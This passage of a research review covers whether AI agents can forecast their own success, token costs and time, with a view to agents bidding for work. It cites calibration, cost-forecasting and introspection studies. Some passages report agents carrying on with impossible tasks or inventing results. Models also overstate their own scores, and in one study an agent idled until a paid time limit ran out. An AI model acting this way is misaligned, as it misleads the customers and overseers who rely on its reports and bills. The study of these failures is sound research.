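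The original SWE-bench Pro had so many faulty tasks that Dan and colleagues had to repair or discard most of them. Faulty tests probably also weakened the discrimination that Kaddour and colleagues measured, since a reviewer that correctly approves a good repair gets no credit if the test rejects it. But faulty tests are unlikely to explain all of the overconfidence. GPT failed 65 of its 100 tasks, and 38 of those failures would have to be good repairs for its ordinary reviews to be right on average. For Gemini, 55 of its 78 failures would have to be good repairs.

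### Recognising a job that nobody can do

Agents seem to find it easier to recognise tasks that no agent could complete than to predict their own success. Chen and colleagues at Salesforce made solvable tasks impossible by removing something the task required, writing contradictory instructions or hiding an obstacle that the agent would discover only during the work. They tested GPT-5.5 on command-line tasks and simulated customer service for a shop. When they asked it for the probability that a command-line task was feasible, its answers separated possible from impossible tasks with an AUROC of 0.89. The test is somewhat artificial because the researchers created the obstacle in each impossible task.

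On 64 impossible command-line tasks, the agent identified the true obstacle in 54 (84.4%) but responded properly in only 26 (40.6%). To respond properly, it had to abandon the task and give the correct reason in a written notice, without inventing a result. Stopping but recording the wrong reason also counted as a failure, so the difference between the two figures overstates how often the agent knowingly carried on.

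The team then tried to improve the agent's behaviour by changing its scaffold but not the model. Another copy of GPT-5.5 proposed changes to the instructions, automatic checks and rules for stopping. In each of eight rounds, the researchers tested three proposals and kept the best scaffold so far. When they rewarded only proper responses to impossible tasks, the score on the command-line tasks rose from 45.3% to 93.8%.

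The researchers had used these same tasks to choose the scaffold, so the score is weak evidence of performance on new ones. They did not fully test the chosen scaffold's responses on new impossible command-line tasks, but they did test this for customer service. There, the score on the original tasks had risen from 42.2% to 60.9%. On new impossible tasks, the agent responded properly in 8 of 32 cases, the same as before the changes, and the number of new solvable tasks it completed fell from 19 of 32 to 9.

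A second search also rewarded the agent for completing solvable tasks. On the command-line tasks used in the search, proper responses rose from 53.1% to 76.6%, and completed solvable tasks rose from 55.8% to 72.1%. On the new customer-service tasks, the resulting agent completed 19 of 32 solvable tasks and responded properly to 10 of 32 impossible ones. With only one attempt per task, the two extra proper responses could easily be due to chance. Obstacles that appeared only during the work remained the hardest, and none of the scaffolds led the agent to abandon any of the 11 new customer-service tasks with such obstacles.

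The two customer service scaffolds also show that agents with similar judgment can behave very differently. When asked, the model told possible tasks from impossible ones about equally well with either scaffold, but it completed 28% of the new solvable tasks with one and 59% with the other. An operator who tested only the agent's stated judgments would have missed this difference.

Asking the agent to reconsider sometimes helped. In customer service, one neutral request led it to correct 58% of its wrong judgments about whether a task was feasible and to abandon only 2.5% of its right ones. Among the solvable tasks that it had first judged correctly, the request led it to refuse 3.5%.

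In another test, the scaffold could write the notice that a task was impossible. This produced valid notices for 53 of the 64 command-line tasks, but the researchers gave the model no credit for them. That rule is right for testing what a model does with its knowledge, though a customer who pays for the model and scaffold together has no reason to care which of them stopped the job.

### Whether stronger agents are less overconfident

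Overconfidence has to shrink as success rates approach 100%, even if self-knowledge does not improve. According to *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Claude Fable 5 passed 83 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. If it had forecast 100% on every task, it would have been only 7 points overconfident, but its forecasts would not have identified any of the six tasks it failed. The same effect partly explains GLM-5.2's smaller error in *Blind Spots*. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 73% of tasks, so it could not have been more than 27 points overconfident, while Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 points.

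A fairer comparison needs tasks that strong models still often fail. *EmbodiedMonitor* tests recent models on such tasks, though not the strongest of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. The models that completed more tasks generally also judged their progress more accurately. The results did not always match the makers' own rankings of their models. GPT-6.1 Terra did better than GPT-6.1 Sol both at the tasks and at judging its own work, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5.5. All eight models were overconfident.

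*AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to estimate their scores on large programming jobs, where hidden tests give each run a score from 0 to 100%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, and their estimates had little relation to their actual scores on each job. Of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated consistently, and several times estimated a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points, but it could still be far too optimistic when it did very badly. On a job involving the source code of the PHP programming language, both newer models estimated about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

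Like Claude Opus 5, some GPT models in Fradkin and Krishnan's MarketBench underestimated themselves. An operator therefore can't correct a new model's forecasts by subtracting the previous model's error. Subtracting Claude Opus 4.8's 20-point overestimate from Claude Opus 5's forecasts would have made most of them worse.

Failures may also become harder to spot as agents improve. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the judges accepted a larger share of failed repairs from more successful agents, with a correlation of about 0.78. All the agents used one scaffold, and the study did not test whether improving an agent causes the higher acceptance rate. If it does, a customer will receive fewer bad repairs from a stronger agent, but a model reviewing the repairs will be less likely to catch each bad one.

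## Experiments on cost: can an agent say what a job will consume?

Misjudging the cost of an attempt can make an agent's break-even bid as wrong as misjudging its chance of success. With a 50% chance and an expected cost of $10, the web-shop agent bids $20. If the attempt actually costs $20, the agent needs $40 to break even, the same as if the attempt cost $10 and its chance were 25%.

An agent that overestimates its chance of success will also tend to underestimate its costs, because failed runs tend to use more tokens than successful ones. Suppose a successful repair costs $8 and a failed one $16. If the agent has a 50% chance of success, an attempt costs $12 on average and the break-even bid is $24. An agent that wrongly puts its chance at 80% expects to spend only $9.60 and bids $12. If it had known the true average cost, the same overconfidence would have led it to bid $15.

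### Why the bill grows faster than the work

At every step, the scaffold sends the model the whole conversation again, including the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the results of its commands. Suppose a conversation starts at 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. Over n steps the model reads

10,000 × n + 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. This comes to 580,000 for 20 steps and 1.96 million for 40, so doubling the steps more than triples the input. The order of the work matters too. In a 40-step job, a 10,000-token file adds 350,000 tokens if the agent opens it at step 5, but only 50,000 if it opens it at step 35.

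Providers reduce the cost by caching: they store text the model has already processed and charge less to read it again. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5's prices per million tokens as $1.25 for new input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output. The researchers found that cached input was still the largest expense at every stage of Claude Sonnet 4.5's software repairs, because there was so much of it. By contrast, Smékal (2026) found in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* that Kimi K3's output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the bill. An agent therefore needs to know how its provider charges for each kind of token to turn a token forecast into a price.

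### How much the cost varies

Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt all 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified, four times each, using the OpenHands scaffold. The newest models were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A repair used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code. The task that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest.

Human ratings of difficulty only weakly predicted how many tokens a repair used, so an agent that prices a job by how hard it would be for a person will often be wrong. Experts had estimated how long a professional developer would need for each repair. Kendall's tau between these estimates and the tokens used was 0.32, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. Of the repairs rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an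 hour.

Costs also varied when an agent repeated the same task. In the body of the paper, the most expensive of an agent's four runs cost about twice as much as the least expensive, averaged over all the tasks. The abstract gives a difference of up to 30 times, but that is the most extreme case, so the average is the better guide to an ordinary job.

Two later studies support the smaller figure. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found that the largest of ten runs typically used 2.5 times as many input tokens as the smallest. Smékal ran Kimi K3 15 times in each of many settings and found a typical spread of a factor of 1.34, so about two thirds of runs cost between 75% and 134% of the usual amount. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this spread implies that the most expensive run would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest among four runs,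 and 2.5 times as much among ten. The three studies therefore agree closely, although they used different models and tasks.

A 30-fold difference is far outside such a curve, so a few runs probably go wrong in unusual ways. Bai and colleagues found that agents in expensive runs kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The extra spending brought little benefit, as success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off.

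### Asking the agent before it starts

Bai and colleagues asked each agent to estimate how many tokens it would use to make the repair, without making it. The agent could first look through the program and run existing tests. The prompt included a worked example and asked for separate estimates of input and output tokens at each stage of the job.

The highest correlation between forecast and actual token counts was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation between tasks. Input was harder to predict than output for every model except Kimi K2. All eight models usually forecast too few tokens, and their input forecasts stayed low even when actual input reached millions of tokens.

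The worked example might have caused the low forecasts by suggesting a typical figure, so the researchers tried removing it. Most models then failed to follow the instructions. The two that still did, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave even lower forecasts, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example had evidently helped. An operator could correct the average underestimate by multiplying every forecast by a fixed number, but this would leave the correlation unchanged, and the agent would still confuse jobs that consume little with jobs that consume a lot.

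The forecast also costs money. It cost less than 6% of the price of the repair for GPT-5.2, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more than 200% for two older Claude models. A bidder pays for the forecast whether or not it gets the job. If a repair costs $10 and a forecast costs $3.20, an agent that wins one auction in five spends $16 on forecasts for each job it wins.

### Forecasts from past runs and work in progress

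A cheaper approach is to train a small program on records of earlier runs. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) did this in *TokenCast*, using 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks, including software repairs and questions that required a search. Their program forecasts the total cost before a task starts and the remaining cost after each call to the model. It also forecasts the cost of each call, both just before the call and while the model is writing.

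TokenCast describes any stretch of work by the number of calls (n), the tokens it adds to the conversation (g), and its cost beyond rereading the text that was there at the start (b). If stretch B follows stretch A, the combined extra cost is

b(A then B) = b(A) + b(B) + n(B) × g(A).

The last term accounts for every call in B reading what A added. If A adds 20,000 tokens and B takes 15 calls, this rereading alone comes to 300,000 tokens. TokenCast predicts these quantities with decision trees, from evidence such as the size of the last call, the items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of recent calls without progress.

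The researchers compared TokenCast with the agents' own forecasts and with a baseline, the median of past runs by the same model on the same kind of task. The table gives the average error on software repairs, in thousands of tokens.

| Model | Before the task: TokenCast | Agent | Past median | After each call: TokenCast | Agent | Past median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 | 152 | 179 | 80 | 126 | 130 |
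| Claude Opus 4.6 | 151 | 139 | 171 | 89 | 122 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 | 164 | 193 | 70 | 132 | 151 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 213 | 195 | 232 | 106 | 158 | 177 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 192 | 221 | 284 | 124 | 173 | 198 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 272 | 265 | 302 | 152 | 214 | 218 |

The forecasts the agents made before the task had 12 to 22% less error than the past median, and for three of the six models they beat TokenCast. They were still rough, with GPT-5.4 off by 152,000 tokens on average when its median repair used 245,000 tokens in one scaffold and 315,000 in the other. Once work had begun, the agents' advantage over the past median shrank to between 2 and 13%, while TokenCast's grew. The agents seem to have learned something useful by inspecting the job but to have made poor use of what happened afterwards.

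The pattern was similar across all the tasks and models. TokenCast had 2.2% more error than the best rival method in each case when predicting before the task, and 27.8% less when predicting after each call. A bidder has to name its price before the task, when TokenCast had no advantage over the best rival.

The agents also gave ranges that were too narrow. The ranges they gave before starting a task were meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time, but did so only 52.7% of the time. TokenCast's ranges contained it 82.0% of the time and were about twice as wide. The comparison favours TokenCast somewhat, because the researchers had adjusted its ranges using other tasks but had not adjusted the agents' ranges.

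TokenCast is less accurate without records of similar tasks. On an unfamiliar kind of task, its error in forecasting the remaining cost was 1.47 times that of the agents' own forecasts. After training on 20 tasks of that kind, the ratio fell to 0.85. An agent's own estimate is therefore most useful where nobody has yet collected records.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tested agents' forecasts of how much more a job would consume. At each step, five models had to give a range or say that the job had become impossible. The four settings were a puzzle, web search, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining consumption more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the job feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

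Late warnings can still save money. Stopping each run the first time the model called the job impossible would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose the web-shop agent succeeds half the time, earns $40 for each success and spends $10 on each failure. If stopping early halves the cost of failures but lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points, the agent saves $2.50 per job on average and gives up $1.20 in payments (3% of $40).

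### How long the work takes

An agent that has a deadline or rents machines by the hour also has to forecast how long a job will take. *AgentTime* asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them on the same tasks in separate runs without a limit. The typical error in the table is the factor by which a typical forecast was too high or too low.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts too long | Typical error |
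|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 times |

All three agents' forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the length of the task. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. Older models had hardly distinguished between tasks. When asked to rebuild a program from scratch, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 usually forecast about an hour and a half. Opus happened to take 85 minutes on average and so looked well calibrated, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes.

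Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, also found that models overestimate how long short tasks will take them. GPT-5's median forecast was 6 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. He notes that models learn from training how long tasks take people but cannot observe their own speed, which depends on the hardware and the provider. Agents can make up for this by reading clocks. When *AgentTime* asked agents how long a finished job had taken, Sol's estimates were typically off by 7%, but they were off by a factor of more than 5 after the researchers removed timestamps and other clues from the record.

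Astra was much better at working for a set time than at forecasting how long a job needs. When *AgentTime* told agents how long to work, Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of only 1.18. But in 14 of the 158 runs whose records the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then paused until the time was up, so a customer paying by the hour would have paid for idle time.

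The agents mostly overestimated how long jobs would take, whereas those in the token studies mostly underestimated how many tokens they would use. The models and tasks differed, so the contrast may not be general. One possible reason is that written accounts of human work make jobs look slow, while few texts describe how often an agent rereads its own conversation.

### What better knowledge could remove

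Part of every cost error comes from not knowing what a task usually costs, and part from chance. For an agent that attempts the same task many times,

average squared error = (forecast − average cost)² + variance of the cost between runs.

Better knowledge can eliminate the gap between the forecast and the average cost, but it can't reduce the variance between runs, because nobody can know before the work starts how a particular run will go.

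Smékal's experiment suggests how much of the error in predicting costs comes from lack of knowledge and how much from chance. He ran Kimi K3 on five software repairs, with 11 descriptions of each task and three levels of reasoning effort, and predicted the average cost of each combination over 15 runs. When he predicted a new task's costs using only data from the other four tasks, the typical error was 161%. One trial run of the new task, costing 11 cents, cut this to 36%, and ten runs cut it to 25%. Averaging removes most of the chance variation, so nearly all of this error came from lack of knowledge. Chance was a smaller problem, since a forecaster that knew every average exactly would typically miss the cost of a single run by only about 20%.

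Chance probably affects cost more on harder jobs. Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so the sample contained few long failures. Bai and colleagues also found that costs varied more between runs on expensive tasks. A trial run is poorly suited to pricing a single job, since it may complete the repair before the agent bids. It makes more sense for an operator who expects many similar jobs.

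A bidder can learn something about a job's likely token use without a trial. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had agents review and fix 465 code changes, using three models. Each extra point on a ten-point scale of code quality went with 3.5 to 6.1% lower token use. This implies that typical good code in the sample would take 22 to 35% fewer tokens than typical poor code. The link disappeared when the researchers controlled for file size, so a bidder might learn as much from the files' length.

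Chance does limited harm to an operator who takes many jobs, because lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out, but an operator whose forecasts are always too low loses money on every job. Rare runaway runs are more dangerous than ordinary variation. If 49 of 50 attempts cost $10 and one costs $300, the average is $15.80, and an agent that bases its bids on the usual cost will lose money. The operator can limit this loss without predicting which attempt will run away. A scaffold that stops every attempt at $20 lowers the average to $10.20, but it abandons one job in 50.

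## Whether models know themselves better than others know them

An agent may correctly predict that it will fail to fix an obscure log-in fault only because most agents fail at obscure faults, and anyone who knew the fault could have made the same forecast. Researchers test whether a model has special knowledge of itself by comparing its forecasts with those of an outsider that has the same information, such as another model that has seen the same task. If the model predicts its own performance better than the outsider does, it has what philosophers call privileged access. This matters in a market because a bid adds value only if it gives the buyer information they could not have got elsewhere.

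Ordinary calibration experiments don't answer this question. For example, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B gave identical forecasts for the authentication task, and those forecasts may have been based only on the task, not on anything specific to either model.

### Nine evaluations and an outside view

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how language models behaved in nine evaluations and then had the models predict the results. The twelve entries were six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested once with reasoning off and once with a little reasoning. Eight of the evaluations concern conduct, such as whether a model lies under pressure or breaks an airline's rules when a customer insists, and only one, called Capability, concerns success.

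Each evaluation covers a range of situations. In one evaluation, the model answers exam questions in many subjects, a user insists that a wrong option is right, and the researchers record how often the model abandons its correct answer in each subject. The model then predicts these rates. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. A high score means the model can predict in which subjects it will give way most often, even if all its predictions are ten percentage points too low.

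Each model made two sets of forecasts about itself, one from only a description of each situation and one after seeing the exact questions. As a control, Blandfort and Pawar gave a model the same questions but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do. They also scored the other models' predictions about themselves as forecasts of the model under test. Another forecast used only the average of the other models' actual behavior. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down their main claims before scoring the final set of situations, so they could not choose the claims to fit the results.

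| Source of the forecast | All nine evaluations | Capability only |
|---|---|---|
| The model, given a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Models could hardly predict their own behaviour from a description alone. They did better when given the exact questions, but a model did no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error.

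The average of other models' answers predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. This comparison somewhat favours the other models, because averaging cancels some of the noise in each forecast. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so almost nothing in them was specific to the model that gave them.

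Past records were no more useful to the model they described than to anyone else. A model scored 0.19 when shown its own results from other situations, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, scored 0.28 with the same records. Claude might have been better at interpreting records, so the researchers also had six models read one another's. The models scored 0.24 with their own record and 0.25 with another model's. An agent's log of past jobs therefore gives it an advantage over a buyer only if the buyer can't see the log.

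Asking a model about itself changed how high its predictions were. In the six evaluations where a high rate means bad conduct, models given only a description predicted rates for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. On Capability, they predicted their own accuracy to be 7 points higher. Both shifts made the models look better, but neither improved how accurately the forecasts ranked situations.

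The larger models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller ones'. The estimated gain was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible.

### The evaluation closest to a bid

Most of these results concern how a model will behave, and models may have learned in training to deny bad conduct. Capability is closer to what a bidding agent has to estimate. One test of capability uses 20 multiple-choice questions in each exam subject and has the model predict its accuracy in each. Even after reading the questions, the models' predictions reached only 0.43, while predictions based on other models' exam results reached 0.83. A buyer with those results could identify a model's weak subjects far better than the model could.

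The other models' results predict so well because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation between subjects is specific to one model as

1 − (r / c)².

Here r is the correlation between the model's results and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation any forecaster could reach, given how much chance affects results on a short test. For Capability the answer is about 4%, because r is about 98% of c (1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04).

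Because so little was left to know, a model had almost no chance of beating the outside view on Capability. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge, but much better evidence that buyers don't need the model's opinion to find out which exam subjects it is good at.

Despite the 4% figure, agents may still have useful private information to report about jobs. The figure describes averages over 20 questions, but a job is more like a single question than a subject, and two models with the same average can fail different questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of similar size and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. On the rest, a buyer who judged one model by the other's result would be misled.

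Correlation also misses constant differences between models. If one model were 20 points more accurate than the rest in every subject, the formula would show nothing specific to it, although the difference should change every price the model asks. The estimate also depends on which models the researchers compared. An agent with unusual tools, or with an operator's notes in its memory, might resemble none of them. But a model may be unable to report some of the variation specific to it, so 4% is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could have added on this test.

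The result is harder to explain away for the evaluation of discrimination, which measures whether a model treats applicants for loans, jobs or parole differently by age, sex or race. About 76% of the variation was specific to individual models, and the models saw the questions in full. They still scored 0.26 whether asked about themselves or about AI agents in general. Their answers did add a little to what the other models' behaviour predicted, with a correlation of 0.15 after controlling for that behaviour. This might be a trace of self-knowledge, but a model could also have noticed something in the questions that the other models' average behaviour didn't reflect.

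Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the comparison on single exam questions. They trained Llama-3-70B to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to predict the same about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. The researchers take this as a sign that models have little special knowledge of themselves. However, Llama answered about 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done as well as either model. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence about how well Llama knows itself.

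Once the predictors could see Llama's answer, Qwen judged whether it was correct more accurately than Llama did. The researchers attributed this to Qwen's knowing more of the right answers. They also trained a small model to judge whether answers from another model, Llama-3.1-8B, were correct. Training it on the records of eight models, rather than on Llama-3.1-8B's alone, raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.89, so other models' successes and failures helped to predict Llama-3.1-8B's.

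### Tasks on which models predict themselves best

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024). They asked models about answers the models had not yet written, such as what the second letter of a reply would be or whether the next number in a series would be even. Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model, and a second model, on the same 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour.

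After this training, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. Greater general ability can't explain the result, because each model was the better predictor of itself. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% however many examples it was given.

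The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction, yet its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict its own outputs better than another model can because the two were trained on different data, without any introspection. The experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed is the better answer to this objection, since it compares a model with an earlier version of itself.

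Models' advantage in predicting themselves disappeared on tasks that look more like work. They could not predict the tone of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They could learn to predict whether they would change an answer when a user challenged it, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 74.5% for Llama itself. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its reply internally and then reads off the property it was asked about, which is feasible for one word but not for a whole story.

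Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on newer models and found the same limit. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They tentatively suggest that the computation that produces a reply already contains the reply's properties, so training only has to connect them to an answer, but that no single computation contains a rate across many situations. If they are right, it should be hard to train an agent this way to predict its chance of completing a long repair, because that chance depends on dozens of steps it has not yet taken.

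In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models on a wider range of questions. The nine tasks included predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's answer and how likely the model was to answer correctly. A model's skill was its score minus the score of a simple rule based only on the model's overall pattern of behaviour, such as always giving its average success rate. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. The nominal maximum is 1, but no model could get near that on tasks where the simple rule already scores well.

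GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that they would not change their answer to a simple maths problem if the researchers added a misleading fact, but GPT-5.5 changed its answer in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10. When six well-known models predicted their own accuracy, they averaged 0.79, where the score is 1 minus the squared error. Always predicting 50% would have scored at least 0.75. The prompt even included the correct answer, which a real bidder would not have.

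Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train three smaller models to predict their own behavior. All three improved on average, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks they had not trained on. Yet they did not consistently predict themselves better than other models could. Qwen3-8B predicted how changes to a prompt would affect Llama-3.1-8B's answers better than Llama did, although a self-prediction advantage did appear when the researchers paired Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B. The training seems to have taught the models mainly how language models react to prompts. An agent could use that knowledge to set a better price, but a buyer could train its own model to make the same forecasts.

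### Reports of altered internal activity

In all these experiments, an outsider might in principle work out the answer from the question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested models on something that no reader of the conversation could know. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he might plant a "thought" this way, and he asked whether it noticed one.

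Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept Lindsey had added in about 20% of trials, and almost never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing. The models reported the concept before they had written anything that could have revealed it to them. They may have invented some of the further details, though. One model called the thought "overly intense", which the wording of the prompt could have suggested.

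This is a kind of privileged access, but it may be narrow. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked which one. They also trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads the activations directly, to find the altered sentence. Even in an untrained network, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. This sort of disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find. A model may be able to report the disturbance and still be unable to tell that its next repair will fail.

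### Knowledge inside the model that its answers leave out

The experiment by Rubin and colleagues also shows that a model can contain information that its answers don't reflect. Early in the training of the model OLMo 3 32B, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of its basic training, the model had nearly caught up, with 89.6% against the probe's 99.1%. But when the researchers altered a later layer, the same model was right only 37.7% of the time.

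Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a similar gap in what models know about their own accuracy. They recorded a model's activations after it had read a trivia question but before it began to answer. They then took the difference between the average activations for questions it went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. This difference defined a direction, and they used a new question's position along it to forecast whether the model would answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues had done something similar in 2022 by training an extra output, but this method is simpler and worked well with as few as 160 questions.

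The researchers compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with classifiers that saw only the text of the question. On new trivia questions, one of those classifiers was slightly better than the probe. But the probe's AUROC was 5 to 18 points higher than the best alternative's on questions about which country a city is in, and 10 to 22 points higher on the birth years of well-known people. So the six models tested, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, contained information about their chances of success that their stated confidence did not convey. None of the methods could predict success on maths word problems.

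Such signs may not be private to the model, because another model might show much the same activity when it reads a hard question. Comparing the model with a classifier that sees only text is therefore a weaker test than comparing it with another model. Ashuach and colleagues made the stricter comparison by training probes to predict one model's success from another model's activations. Across all questions, these probes generally did about as well as probes trained on the first model's own activations.

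But models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, which could hide any private knowledge. On questions where two models had different results, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's did for facts, and no better for maths. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from memory, since the question doesn't show what a model happened to retain from training. The gap probably overstates the private knowledge, because on these questions one model succeeds only when the other fails, so signs that the other model will succeed are misleading. But that problem would also affect maths, where no gap appeared.

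Probes that read a model's activations while it writes may reveal no more than the visible answer does. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible answer predicted whether it was correct at least as well as such probes did. Its experiment with an ant walking on a grid avoids this problem, because nothing in the proposed end position shows whether it is right. On short paths, a probe separated right from wrong positions better than the model's output did, scoring 0.70 against 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out the steps, the probe scored only 0.58 and the output 0.54, because the model had never worked out an answer for the probe to detect.

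The evidence therefore best supports the view that models contain some unreported knowledge of which facts they can recall, and that a small part of it is specific to each model. There is no comparable evidence for long repairs. Blandfort and Pawar did not examine activations, so they leave open whether their models lacked this knowledge or had it but did not report it. Even where a probe does better than stated confidence, the comparison is uneven. Researchers train the probe on hundreds or thousands of questions with known results, while the model states its confidence without having learned which of its internal signals go with success.

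A probe's reading could still go into a bid, since whoever runs the model can take the reading without asking the model to assess itself. The reading would be private information only when the buyer can't run the same model. If the weights are public, a buyer can run its own copy on the same question and get the same reading.

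## Contracts, auctions and job markets run as experiments

An agent has to use some estimate of its own abilities when it accepts a job or names a price, even if it knows no more about itself than an outsider does. Several research teams have tested how language models do this by offering them contracts, turning their forecasts into bids, or having them compete in simulated markets. The money was imaginary, so the results only show how models act when told to maximise profit with nothing at stake.

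### Accepting or declining a contract

In one of their experiments, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them. In the instructions, the researchers urged caution and described a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

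The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Each of the nine contracts could be solvable or not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences, and every model was tested on all 512. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

All the models were still overconfident at the ninth contract, where their stated chances of success averaged more than 50%. But some had become much more selective. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts from the fifth one on, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and earned almost nothing.

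The models that earned more had hardly improved at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, and Sonnet 3.5 had not improved at all. The researchers therefore attribute the extra profit mainly to accepting fewer contracts. Accepting fewer contracts at random would not have helped, though, because on these terms

average profit per contract offered = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted).

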